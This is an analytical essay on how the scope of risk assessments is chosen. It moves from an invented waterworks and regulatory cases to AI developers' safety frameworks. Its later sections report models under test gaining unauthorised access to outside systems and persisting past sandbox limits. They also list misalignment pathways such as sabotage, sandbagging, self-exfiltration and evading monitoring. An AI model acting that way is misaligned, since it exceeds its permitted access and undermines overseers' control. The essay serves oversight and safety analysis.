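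A protocol from a major nuclear power plant study also gives experts some room to question a model. They first exchange views about a risk issue, then study it separately, and meet again to discuss their approaches but not their probabilities. Each expert then gives probabilities individually, the group discusses the disagreements, and the analysts average the final answers without requiring consensus. Comparing approaches before committing to numbers gives experts a chance to say that the tree lacks a branch, but this helps only if the analysts are willing to redraw it. The Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024) recommends expert judgment for technical issues with sparse data or great uncertainty, but someone must choose the issue before experts can be consulted on it.

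An easier check is to ask the experts directly for the overall probability. Before showing them the waterworks' tree, the analyst asks how often chlorine would drift beyond the fence for any reason. If they say once in 1,000 years and the tree gives once in 7,700, the tree may be missing something. The analyst asks first because people who have already seen a shortened tree give lower estimates of the total.

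People's probabilities for the parts often don't add up to their probability for the whole, even when the list of parts is complete, so a mismatch does not always mean that a pathway is missing. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt treat the mismatch as an error that analysts can easily correct by explaining that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events must add up. But an expert who then lowers his total to 0.00013 removes the only clue to the missing pathway. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also suggest asking for the ratio between the parts and applying it to the total. With leaks and hoses at 10 to 3, a total of 0.001 would become 0.00077 for leaks and 0.00023 for hoses. The overall risk would then be about right, but the company would spend its money on better hoses instead of the missing pathway. It seems wiser to look for an explanation before correcting the mismatch.

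### Fixing the scope and building rival models

The most direct way to stop an interested party from choosing the scope is to have someone else choose it, such as a regulator that specifies the hazards, time period and outcomes in its rules. Alternatively, the analysts can file their scope before they calculate anything, give a reason for every later change, and also publish the result under the original scope.

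Prescribing the scope of an assessment has had mixed results. The Kansas laboratory's assessors had to cover all 50 years but still chose how well masks would work. Under Canada's lifetime horizon for cancer drugs, companies still had to project how long patients would live. A rule settles the choices it names, but the remaining choices then matter more. Regulators can also have interests of their own, as critics said of California's campaign against the fruit fly.

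Filing the scope early protects against people who would change it because they dislike the answer, but it protects less against people who can guess the answer in advance. The waterworks' engineers know from experience that maintenance causes most of the trouble, so they can predict which scope will look better without a calculation. Early filing also discourages honest revision, although keeping both versions on file removes much of this problem.

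With rival models, no single team decides the model's structure. Each team gets the same access to the site and writes its own hazard list, without terms of reference that settle the list in advance. If one team reports 0.00013 releases a year at the waterworks and another reports 0.00113, comparing their lists shows why within minutes. Averaging the two estimates to get 0.00063 would hide the disagreement that the exercise is meant to reveal. The NICE appraisals show that rival models expose differences, but that those differences can be hard to trace when the models have little in common.

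Recalculating a single model under every combination of disputed choices takes fewer resources than building a second full model. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, call this the "modelling of the modelling process" and compare it to following every path in a branching garden instead of one. It is a good way to measure the combined effect of the disputed choices. But it covers only the choices that somebody has noticed, and at the waterworks nobody had identified maintenance as a choice.

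### Publishing and rating assumptions

An assessor can also publish what he left out and why. The discussion paper *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) proposes that journals, agencies and regulators ask modellers to discuss a model's purpose and funding, its assumptions, and the processes and variables it includes or excludes. The waterworks assessor would then explain his omission: "We excluded maintenance because the permit system prevents work on pressurised pipes." A reviewer could check this reason against the permit records, much as he can check a failure rate.

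People can publish only the exclusions they know about. Lo Piano and colleagues quote the philosopher Elijah Millgram's remark that even a model's builders usually won't remember many of its assumptions. A determined company could also hide an important exclusion among many trivial ones. Ranking the assumptions helps, and Dutch researchers developed a way to do this that also raises the question of motive.

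Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2005), in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*, begin by listing every assumption, stated or unstated, in the chain of calculations. Experts and preferably stakeholders then pick the important ones and score each from 0 to 2 on six criteria:

- how far limits on time, money or data forced the choice
- how plausible the assumption is
- how many alternatives the analyst had
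- whether other analysts would have made the same assumption
- whether stakeholders would have made it
- how sensitive the choice is to the analyst's own views and interests

The 2011 journal article *A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments* describes a method in which participants score each assumption on how much room it leaves for the analyst's values, with a lower score meaning more room. They also score how strongly the assumption affects the result, with 0 for the strongest effect. An assumption that scores low on both is a weak link, which the analysts should vary, replace or at least explain to readers in something like the leaflet that comes with a medicine.

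Kloprogge and colleagues tried the method on two estimates in a Dutch environmental outlook from 2000. One was the number of deaths and emergency hospital admissions caused by ozone, for which the final list contained 24 assumptions. Five experts scored the 14 most important. The table gives their average scores for the four assumptions that they identified as weak links and for one that they did not.

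| Assumption | Sensitivity to the analyst's views and interests | Average of all six criteria | Effect on the result | Weak link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relative risk is uncertain in the step from ozone to health | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Background ozone worldwide stays constant | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Today's worst weather for ozone will also be the worst in future | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes |
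| Emission trends are harmonised across Europe | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Harm rises in a straight line with ozone | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | No |

The experts rated the straight-line assumption as the most sensitive of all 14 to the analyst's views and interests, and thought he had plenty of alternatives. It was still not classed as a weak link, because the average gives all six criteria equal weight and every expert gave it the top score for agreement among peers. Three of the four weak links scored well on interests and badly on other criteria. Anyone who uses the method to look for motive should therefore read the interests scores separately. Agreement among peers is some reassurance, unless the whole field has the same clients.

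The trial gives some evidence that this kind of review finds omissions. At the workshop, the experts added at least two of the four weak links, about the relative risk and the background ozone, which were missing from the list the researchers had prepared from documents and interviews. Participants said afterwards that they felt the group had found all the main assumptions. This is less reassuring, because a shortened fault tree also looks complete to the people who use it.

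Kloprogge and colleagues think it impossible to assess how far values shaped an assumption, partly because the analyst won't know. The scores measure how much room there was for values to shape it. The results also depended on who took part and how the session ran. The group working on the other estimate, the length of the growing season, stopped at seven key assumptions. The ozone group had lost three participants at the last minute, and with them some of the relevant expertise.

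### Sensitivity auditing

Ordinary sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs to find which ones drive the result. Done well, it varies them all together, because inputs can interact. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, borrow a comparison with a scaffold made of several ladders, which nobody would test by shaking one ladder at a time. But even a thorough analysis succeeds only if the analysts have identified every source of uncertainty and the model is relevant to the question. It can't test the effect of leaving a pathway out of the model, because an omitted pathway has no input to vary.

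Saltelli and colleagues therefore proposed sensitivity auditing, a set of seven rules for examining the whole modelling process. Several concern ordinary good practice, such as transparency and a proper sensitivity analysis. Two directly address model structure. Auditors should look for assumptions, including whatever the modellers "assumed out", and check that the model answers the right question before checking the calculations. The auditors should include outsiders with a stake or local knowledge as well as accredited experts.

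One of their examples concerns power lines. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands found a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead lines. The ministry asked the national public health institute how large the risk would be if the lines caused the disease, and the institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, against a national total of about 110. De Jong and others later reviewed the calculation with a group that included the institute's own experts. They began with a list of 35 assumptions, which the group completed and ranked by likely influence on the result.

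The top-ranked assumption was that power lines cause leukaemia. If they don't, the answer is zero regardless of the rest of the calculation. This assumption was part of the ministry's question and was not introduced by the institute. The workshop also found that the most problematic assumptions came before the institute's model, hidden in figures taken from other fields, such as the relative risks from pooled studies of patients. An expert who checked only the institute's calculations would have missed them. Nothing in this account suggests a motive, but it shows that auditors can find a structural choice made by the client.

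The case for sensitivity auditing rests on examples like this, mostly told by people who helped develop it. They show that auditors can find hidden assumptions, but not how often auditors miss them or whether assessments improve afterwards. Lo Piano and colleagues say that the European Commission recommends the approach, but that is evidence of its standing more than of its effect. Auditors also can't always tell how much an exclusion matters. When Lo Piano and colleagues applied the rules to PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, they could point to pupils whom some countries had left out, but they couldn't analyse how far the scores depended on the modelling choices because the data weren't available.

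### Incident records

Comparing a model with past accidents requires less imagination than any of these procedures. The reviewer collects reports of releases at similar plants and tries to place each one on a branch of the tree. If a release fits no branch, the model is missing a pathway.

Suppose 500 waterworks like the invented one have kept good records for 20 years, or 10,000 plant-years in total. The two-pathway model predicts 1.3 releases over that period, and the full model predicts 11.3. If the records contain 11 releases, the chance of seeing so many under the two-pathway model is less than one in a million, and about ten of the reports will mention a maintenance crew. An analyst could then tell from the records that the two-pathway total is too low and that the model needs a maintenance branch.

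The plant's own records would be nearly useless for telling which model is right. Over 20 years the full model predicts 0.02 releases and the shortened one 0.003, so we would expect none under either. Keeping records also requires choosing a scope, as the influenza dispute over which infections to count showed. The operator often keeps the records and may classify a release during maintenance as a workplace injury.

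Past data can also come from an unusually favorable period. Before the financial crisis, banks bundled as many as two thousand mortgages into a single security and priced it with a formula that included the correlation between defaults. Saltelli and colleagues explain that the data used to estimate this correlation covered only a short period of rising house prices, so the chance of joint default looked very low. For a new technology, there may be no comparable record. Near misses and experience with similar equipment help, but somebody has to decide what counts as similar.

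### What reviewers agree to review

The value of external review as a safeguard depends on the reviewer's instructions. Suppose the waterworks hires an independent engineer to review the frequencies in its event tree. He compares the leak and hose frequencies with industry data, finds them reasonable, checks the addition and signs his report. Every statement in it is true. The company then announces that an independent expert has confirmed its estimate, and most readers will assume that he also looked for other ways the gas could escape, which he was not asked to do.

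A reviewer may have thought of maintenance, but his contract doesn't pay him to study it, he has no access to the maintenance logs, and if he mentions it in his covering letter, he may be told that it is outside the scope of the review. The narrower his instructions, the less evidence his approval provides about the risk, although the public may find it just as reassuring.

The nuclear industry has gone further than most in telling reviewers what to examine. A clarification to its risk assessment standard, hosted by Sandia National Laboratories, requires peer reviewers to assess whether the assumptions are appropriate. They must check enough of the assessment to agree on whether it meets each applicable requirement, but they don't have to check every aspect against every requirement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed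 Activities* lets the agency's staff rely on this peer review instead of reviewing the basic model in depth, so they can concentrate on key assumptions and areas where the peer reviewers had concerns.

This is a sensible use of scarce experts, and it reaches structure better than a check of failure rates would. But the two reviews aren't fully independent, because if the peer reviewers overlook a pathway, they won't flag it, and the regulator's staff will have less reason to look there. An interested party also drafted the first version of what reviewers of advanced reactors' risk assessments should look for. The Nuclear Energy Institute submitted this guidance, *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR Standard*, to the Commission for endorsement on behalf of its members. This isn't evidence of slanted reviews, since the Commission could refuse or demand changes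 and the industry's engineers know the subject.

Reviewers would be more likely to catch omissions if the regulator or the affected residents had a say in their instructions, and if those instructions appeared next to the verdict. Reviewers could also list the hazards themselves before reading the client's list, so that the finished diagram doesn't limit what they think of.

### The price of a wider scope

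All of these procedures tend to make assessments larger, which takes more of the analysts' time. The added pathways are often the ones with the least data, as with the tanker's loading arm at the ammonia store, so a wider model can be more complete but less reliable. It also gives an interested party more places to insert a convenient number. Involving stakeholders takes further time and money, as Kloprogge and colleagues acknowledge.

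Opponents of a project can also demand a wider scope as a tactic. An objector can name another pathway with almost no effort, but the applicant may need months to analyse it, and delay alone can end a project. A wider scope can also serve people who want a hazard left alone. The National Academies describe American mayors and state officials who resented having to pay for federal environmental rules. They considered a study of chemicals in drinking water irrelevant unless it compared those chemicals with birth defects, traffic accidents and violent crime. A mayor could reasonably want that comparison, but requesting it is also convenient for someone who would prefer not to pay for cleaner water.

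Doubt about the numbers can be put to the same use. Lo Piano and colleagues warn that one party may exaggerate uncertainty to defeat a regulator's assessment, just as another may hide it to make a forecast look precise. They present sensitivity auditing as a tool for both building models and taking them apart. A company's lawyers could therefore use its rules against an honest agency, because any model has hidden assumptions and a hostile auditor will always find some.

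The National Academies say that an assessment must address every outcome that is "reasonably important" to the officials and the affected parties, but people can disagree about what counts as reasonably important. The assessor can settle some of these disagreements by roughly estimating, before agreeing to a full analysis, the most that a proposed pathway could plausibly add to the total. This estimate is a judgment that the company and its opponents will both try to influence, but it can be useful without being accurate. At the waterworks, a vehicle crashing into the chlorine drums once in a million years would add less than 1% even to the shortened total, so anyone who wanted crashes included would have to argue that they are far more common. Someone who wanted maintenance included could underestimate its frequency tenfold and still show that it would raise the company's figure by more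 than three-quarters.

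## Risk models published by AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models also assess how dangerous those models are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which lists the hazards the company will watch for and the capabilities that will trigger extra safeguards. They also publish reports on particular models. In these documents, the companies mostly state their judgments in words such as "low" rather than as probabilities. This gives reviewers few numbers to check and makes the choice of hazards and pathways more important.

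All three companies have a large stake in the results, because a high risk rating can delay a product. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. (The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, led a public statement criticising Anthropic the day before the sale.) The companies also know their models better than outsiders do, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, so the models would be hard to assess without them.

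### Hazards and stages

The table compares Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). The comparison is a little uneven because Anthropic's document assesses particular models and the other two set general rules. Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

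| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Misalignment, automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
| Stages | Mostly use inside the company, with some outside use | Mostly release and internal use, with safeguards during development only at the highest capability level | A model's whole life, in principle |
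| Baseline | Total risk, and the risk that Anthropic adds | What people could do without advanced AI | For manipulation, the additional harm from the model |
| Safeguards | Monitoring will probably catch repeated misbehaviour | Staff judge capability first, then whether safeguards are sufficient | Staff judge capability first, then apply safeguards |

Each company chose which hazards to assess. Google DeepMind involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", and the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

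The lists differ most visibly over hacking. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both track it, but Anthropic's report has no chapter, rating or threshold for it. Even so, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, finds that hacking accounts for more of the changes since the previous report than anything else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had its Mythos models in February 2026 but delayed general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. His account, in a reply reprinted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, suggests that the company neither ignored the danger nor left it out of the report to hide it.

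### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, covered persuasion, the danger that a model could convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. OpenAI scored each model from low to critical in every category and would release only those that scored medium or below after safeguards. In 2024 it gave GPT-4o, then its main model, a medium score for persuasion.

OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. It now tracks a hazard only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

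The criteria are therefore a strict screening rule. Four of them describe the harm, but "measurable" describes how good the available tests are. Under such a rule, the invented waterworks could have left maintenance, its largest source of releases, out of its risk assessment because most of the numbers for that pathway were based on judgment.

OpenAI had a good reason to want measurable hazards, because a threshold that nobody can test for won't trigger any safeguards. It also created research categories for hazards that don't yet meet its criteria, but left out persuasion. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion through its terms of use and misuse investigations. Persuasion also fits poorly with the last criterion, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because a propaganda campaign usually works slowly and people can sometimes correct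 the damage.

Other risk frameworks include harmful manipulation in their scope. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess four hazards, including harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) added it to its own framework that September. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a method for measuring it. Researchers recorded people's attitudes, then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions: no AI, a model not explicitly steered towards manipulation, or a model that was. They measured attitudes and behaviour afterwards.

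This makes it harder to argue that nobody can measure manipulation, and OpenAI itself had published persuasion scores. But changing someone's attitude in an experiment is very different from causing severe harm, and Google DeepMind calls its threshold exploratory.

OpenAI has since covered harmful manipulation in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which it published in May to explain how its practices meet the EU code and Californian law. The company still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework, but the company doesn't appear to have published a new version by late November.

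The evidence that OpenAI removed persuasion for commercial reasons is fairly weak. OpenAI had an interest in doing so, because a model one step more persuasive than GPT-4o would have needed safeguards that lowered its score before release. But a medium score hadn't blocked anything, so OpenAI hadn't received an unwelcome result like the 70% in Kansas. OpenAI also broke no settled convention in April 2025, since the EU code came three months later and Anthropic's risk report has no chapter on persuasion either. OpenAI's two frameworks are better evidence about who controls scope, because the company assesses manipulation where an outside body has listed it as a risk to assess.

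### Risk compared with what rivals already allow

OpenAI's requirement that a harm be new also sets a baseline. Under the 2025 framework, a harm is new if people couldn't cause it at the same scale or cost without advanced AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. An attack that a competent person could already have carried out with a search engine and a textbook wouldn't count as new.

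A rival's model is a convenient baseline for judging risk because it improves every few months. AINews noted that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

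Developers have good reason to measure only added risk. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what difference its decision will make. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model, the company deprives honest users by withholding its own, without protecting anyone. Reporting only total risk would also make a careful company look as dangerous as a careless one.

The risks that each company's model adds don't sum to the total risk from all the models. In a hypothetical example, five companies sell equally capable models, and the availability of these models creates a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe. An attacker needs only one model, so if any single company withdraws its own, the attacker uses another and the chance remains 1%. Each company can therefore truthfully report that it adds no risk, even though the five models together create the 1% chance.

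A moving baseline causes a similar problem over time. If ten releases each raise the yearly chance by 0.1 percentage points over the previous model, the total rises by one point, but no company reports an increase of more than 0.1. Comparing each release with 2021 would prevent this. Companies would still need the comparison with rivals, because a release decision depends partly on what rivals have released.

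Calculations of added risk also usually assume that rivals would behave the same whatever the company did. A company can't consistently make that assumption while taking credit for influencing its rivals. Amodei, for example, says that Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by building AI responsibly at the frontier. If that is right, a careless release by Anthropic would presumably lower the standard, and Anthropic's added risk should include the harm from rivals who followed its example.

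Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic's August report gives both total and added risk. This is better than reporting either alone because it lets readers see how much depends on the baseline. If a company reported total risk while the rating was low and switched to added risk once the rating rose, that would suggest a motivated choice. Neither Anthropic's practice nor OpenAI's clause is evidence of that, although the clause would make such a switch easier.

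### Eight pathways at Anthropic

Anthropic's report runs to 186 pages and sets out its model of misalignment in enough detail for outsiders to criticise the structure. The most useful summary is *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic considers eight pathways, which the post groups into pairs:

- a model makes less than its full effort on safety research, or sabotages particular projects
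- it hides weaknesses in code, or corrupts training data, to help future misaligned models
- it copies itself to outside computers, or keeps running unsupervised inside Anthropic
- it undermines research at other large AI developers, or decisions in major governments

Anthropic then divides the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into three parts. In simplified notation,

$$R = R_{\text{listed}} + R_{\text{unlisted}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

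The first term covers harm that accidental misalignment may cause through the eight pathways, the second covers harm it may cause through other routes, and the third covers misalignment that somebody creates on purpose.

The second term is a residual category, like the one Kaplan and Garrick recommended, and Anthropic deserves credit for including it. The argument that this term is small is much thinner than the rest. Anthropic gives it about two pages, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient", compared with nine pages for the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls the argument unsatisfying because it amounts to staff having tried their best to think of pathways and found these. The people who saw a shortened fault tree for a car also struggled to think of what was missing. If the eight listed pathways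 are as safe as Anthropic believes, a single overlooked one could contribute more risk than all of them combined.

Anthropic discusses four limitations of its analysis: models might hide misbehaviour better than expected, change suddenly as they grow, recognise tests, or misbehave only in circumstances that are hard to find. It does not list the possibility of a missing pathway as a limitation.

### One assumption behind several low ratings

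For the eight listed pathways, Anthropic considers how likely each type of misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and whether safeguards would stop it. Several of the resulting low ratings depend on the claim that models can't hide misbehaviour well. This claim supports the arguments that the absence of observed sabotage is good evidence that there isn't any, and that monitoring would probably catch sabotage if it began. Both arguments fail if models can hide misbehaviour well.

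To illustrate the possible size of this effect with invented figures, suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is severely misaligned without anyone knowing, and a 5% chance that safeguards then fail. Multiplying them gives 0.05%. Now allow a 2% chance that the model is good at hiding, in which case the two probabilities are 20% and 80%. The overall chance becomes 0.98 × 0.0005 + 0.02 × 0.16, or about 0.37%, more than seven times as high. The power cut that disables both safeguards at the waterworks has the same effect. Anthropic acknowledges the danger by putting stronger hidden abilities first in its list of limitations, but a reader can't calculate the effect from ratings such as "low" and "somewhat low".

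The argument about safeguards is also a chain. For most kinds of reversible harm from internal use, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would try more than once, many of the attempts would happen where the company is watching, staff would detect at least one, and they would then prevent the harm. If each step had a 90% chance of holding (again an invented figure), all four would hold only 66% of the time. Here a longer chain makes the result look less safe, because every step has to hold to prevent the harm.

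A risk assessment can also go wrong by assuming that safeguards are running when they aren't. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes 11 months in which Anthropic's filters for biological weapons weren't screening its contractors' exchanges with its models. Anthropic reported this in August and raised its February risk rating, though still to no higher than "low". The February assessment had apparently assumed that the filters covered this traffic, much as the fuel tank model assumed well-maintained safeguards. An outside reviewer could have tested how well the filters recognise dangerous requests without discovering that they weren't running on this traffic.

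### What METR found missing

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. The first, a 2025 pilot, covered nine pathways, according to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*. Anthropic's team wrote a couple of pages of argument for each pathway, the lead author recalled in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for that review.

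Anthropic's next full report, from February 2026, focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks", including the danger that AI might take over AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the argument missed the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. METR also doubted the report's survey evidence, because earlier work had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR's discovery of the missing pathway counts against the idea that structural flaws usually escape notice.

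The criticism may have had some effect. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version of the February report. The August report uses a different threshold, which a LessWrong commenter quotes as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". AI could reach that threshold well before it replaced human researchers. But Anthropic may have had other reasons for the change.

METR had less to work with when it reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions in response to the company's comments. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned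 the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Reviewers who have only the report can test its reasoning, but they can't search the company's records for a pathway that was left out by oversight. Anthropic's report also contains a review by Claude, the company's own family of models, which may help to find errors but isn't an outside review.

None of this is strong evidence that Anthropic chose its pathways to get a low rating. Omitting a pathway always makes the risk look smaller, so the fact that all of Anthropic's omissions do so doesn't show intent. Between February and August, the company raised some of its ratings and disclosed an embarrassing gap in its safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it also admitted being less confident than before about its most capable model, because its most concrete tests no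 longer registered improvements. In such a new field, lack of foresight is enough to explain a short list of pathways.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, models under test reached real organisations' computer systems. These incidents provide an independent check on what the companies' risk models covered. In July, OpenAI's models reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic described its own incidents in the document it filed before selling shares. According to Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026), four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during hacking tests designed by an outside partner, because a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours in these sessions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls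 as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident.

None of the developers' earlier documents appears to treat a test as an initiating event, meaning one that could start an accident. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for models at its highest capability level, "Critical". OpenAI designated its first such model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, so the rule had not applied to any model at the time of the July incident. The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already pointed out that only the hacking category triggered safeguards against misalignment. Anthropic's 2025 pilot considered internal and external use.

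In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defined systemic risk to include severe harm from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". That definition covers testing, but it doesn't require anyone to work out how an accident could start there.

The developers had considered the danger to some extent, since they ran tests in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep a model's actions away from real systems. They seem to have relied on the sandbox to prevent such accidents instead of asking what would happen if it failed. Relying on it is especially risky in a hacking test, because the ability being measured may also help the model get out. In Anthropic's cases, however, human error had left the tests without isolation, so even a weak model might have reached the internet.

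OpenAI offered an explanation in July 2026, when it described another model's unwanted actions during an internal test. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their environment, while the new one often kept trying. Staff who had watched the older models could honestly have thought a sandbox was enough, but they were testing the new models because those models might behave differently.

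### What the developers added afterwards

OpenAI changed which stages its safety work covers. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discussed the growing risks of developing and testing models internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats research as a separate stage, before internal use and release. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rely on sandboxes alone, cut its most advanced training environments off from the live internet, and built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after another incident in September. Constantin estimates the new monitoring's computing overhead at about 20%.

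Anthropic's main change was to its rating of misalignment risk. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company raised it from "very low" to "low" and cited the incidents. None of the pathways listed in Anthropic's report begins with a test, which was also true before, and the only outside organisations it names as places where a model might do harm are other AI developers and governments. An appendix does describe sandboxes and monitoring for training and tests. Anthropic therefore used the incidents as evidence about how its models behave, but didn't add a pathway for how the incidents happened.

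This can be defended, because the list covers only catastrophic harm and the incidents did far less damage. But an event tree for a serious accident often starts with something minor, like the stuck gauge on the fuel tank. A model that breaks into a company during a test could do much more damage if that company runs a hospital network than if it is an ordinary business. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* adds that, when the report came out, Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of another incident involving its Mythos 5 model and Britain's AI Security Institute.

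The best evidence of a motivated choice in these incidents is Anthropic's explanation of them. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose list of complaints Mowshowitz reprints, says that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than evidence of misaligned goals. This explanation treats human error as the cause and shifts attention from the model to the network settings. The configuration error was real, but it explains only why the models could reach outside systems, not why they broke into them. The explanation also favoured the company at a time when Congress was considering AI laws. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better. However, engineers who had just traced a fault to a wrong setting might have written the same thing without thinking about legislation.

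There is only weak evidence that developers omitted the initiating event from their risk models out of self-interest. They did have an interest in excluding tests, since monitoring every stage is expensive and slows research. But after the incidents, OpenAI widened its scope at considerable cost rather than narrowing it in response to an unwelcome result. Three developers also had the same kind of accident, which suggests an industry-wide oversight as much as any one company's interest, although their similar interests could also explain it.

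### What the law leaves to the developer

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation, hacking, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as risks. A company that signs must also look for other serious risks and develop scenarios for each risk it identifies. The company decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. It could therefore assess loss of control without including a scenario in which a test goes wrong.

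The code also requires independent outside evaluation of models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators after a proper search. But an outside evaluator who measures a model's capabilities may not review the company's list of scenarios.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally. They must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to use any. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. As far as anyone has reported, the 2026 incidents fell far below those thresholds. New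 York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar.

The Californian law also partly settles which baseline to use. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source isn't another large AI model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook to show that its model adds no risk, but not to a rival's chatbot. At least for dangerous information, this prevents five companies from each reporting zero added risk by comparing their models with one another's.

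Legal duties can lead companies to publish less as well as more. Calvin complains that Anthropic created a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. A company that must follow whatever it publishes has a reason to promise less, whether or not it means to do less. Anthropic had the opposite incentive when it wrote its share-offering document, because investors can sue over a risk that a company failed to mention. The document lists risks from page 26 to page 120. Infobae found that they include an admission that Anthropic might recognise a jump in its pace of development only after it had happened. The long list suggests that a company will search harder for risk pathways when it is liable for leaving one out. It doesn't show that Anthropic hid anything from its risk report, because the two documents have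 different purposes.

Outside organizations have started to choose some of the questions in assessments of AI developers' risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Assessing four developers on the same question makes it harder for any of them to define the risk in a way that excludes its own weakness. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on setting the scope, resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The arrangement will affect the structure of OpenAI's risk models only if the assessors can insist on adding a pathway that the company would rather leave out.

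## AI risk models by independent researchers and advocates

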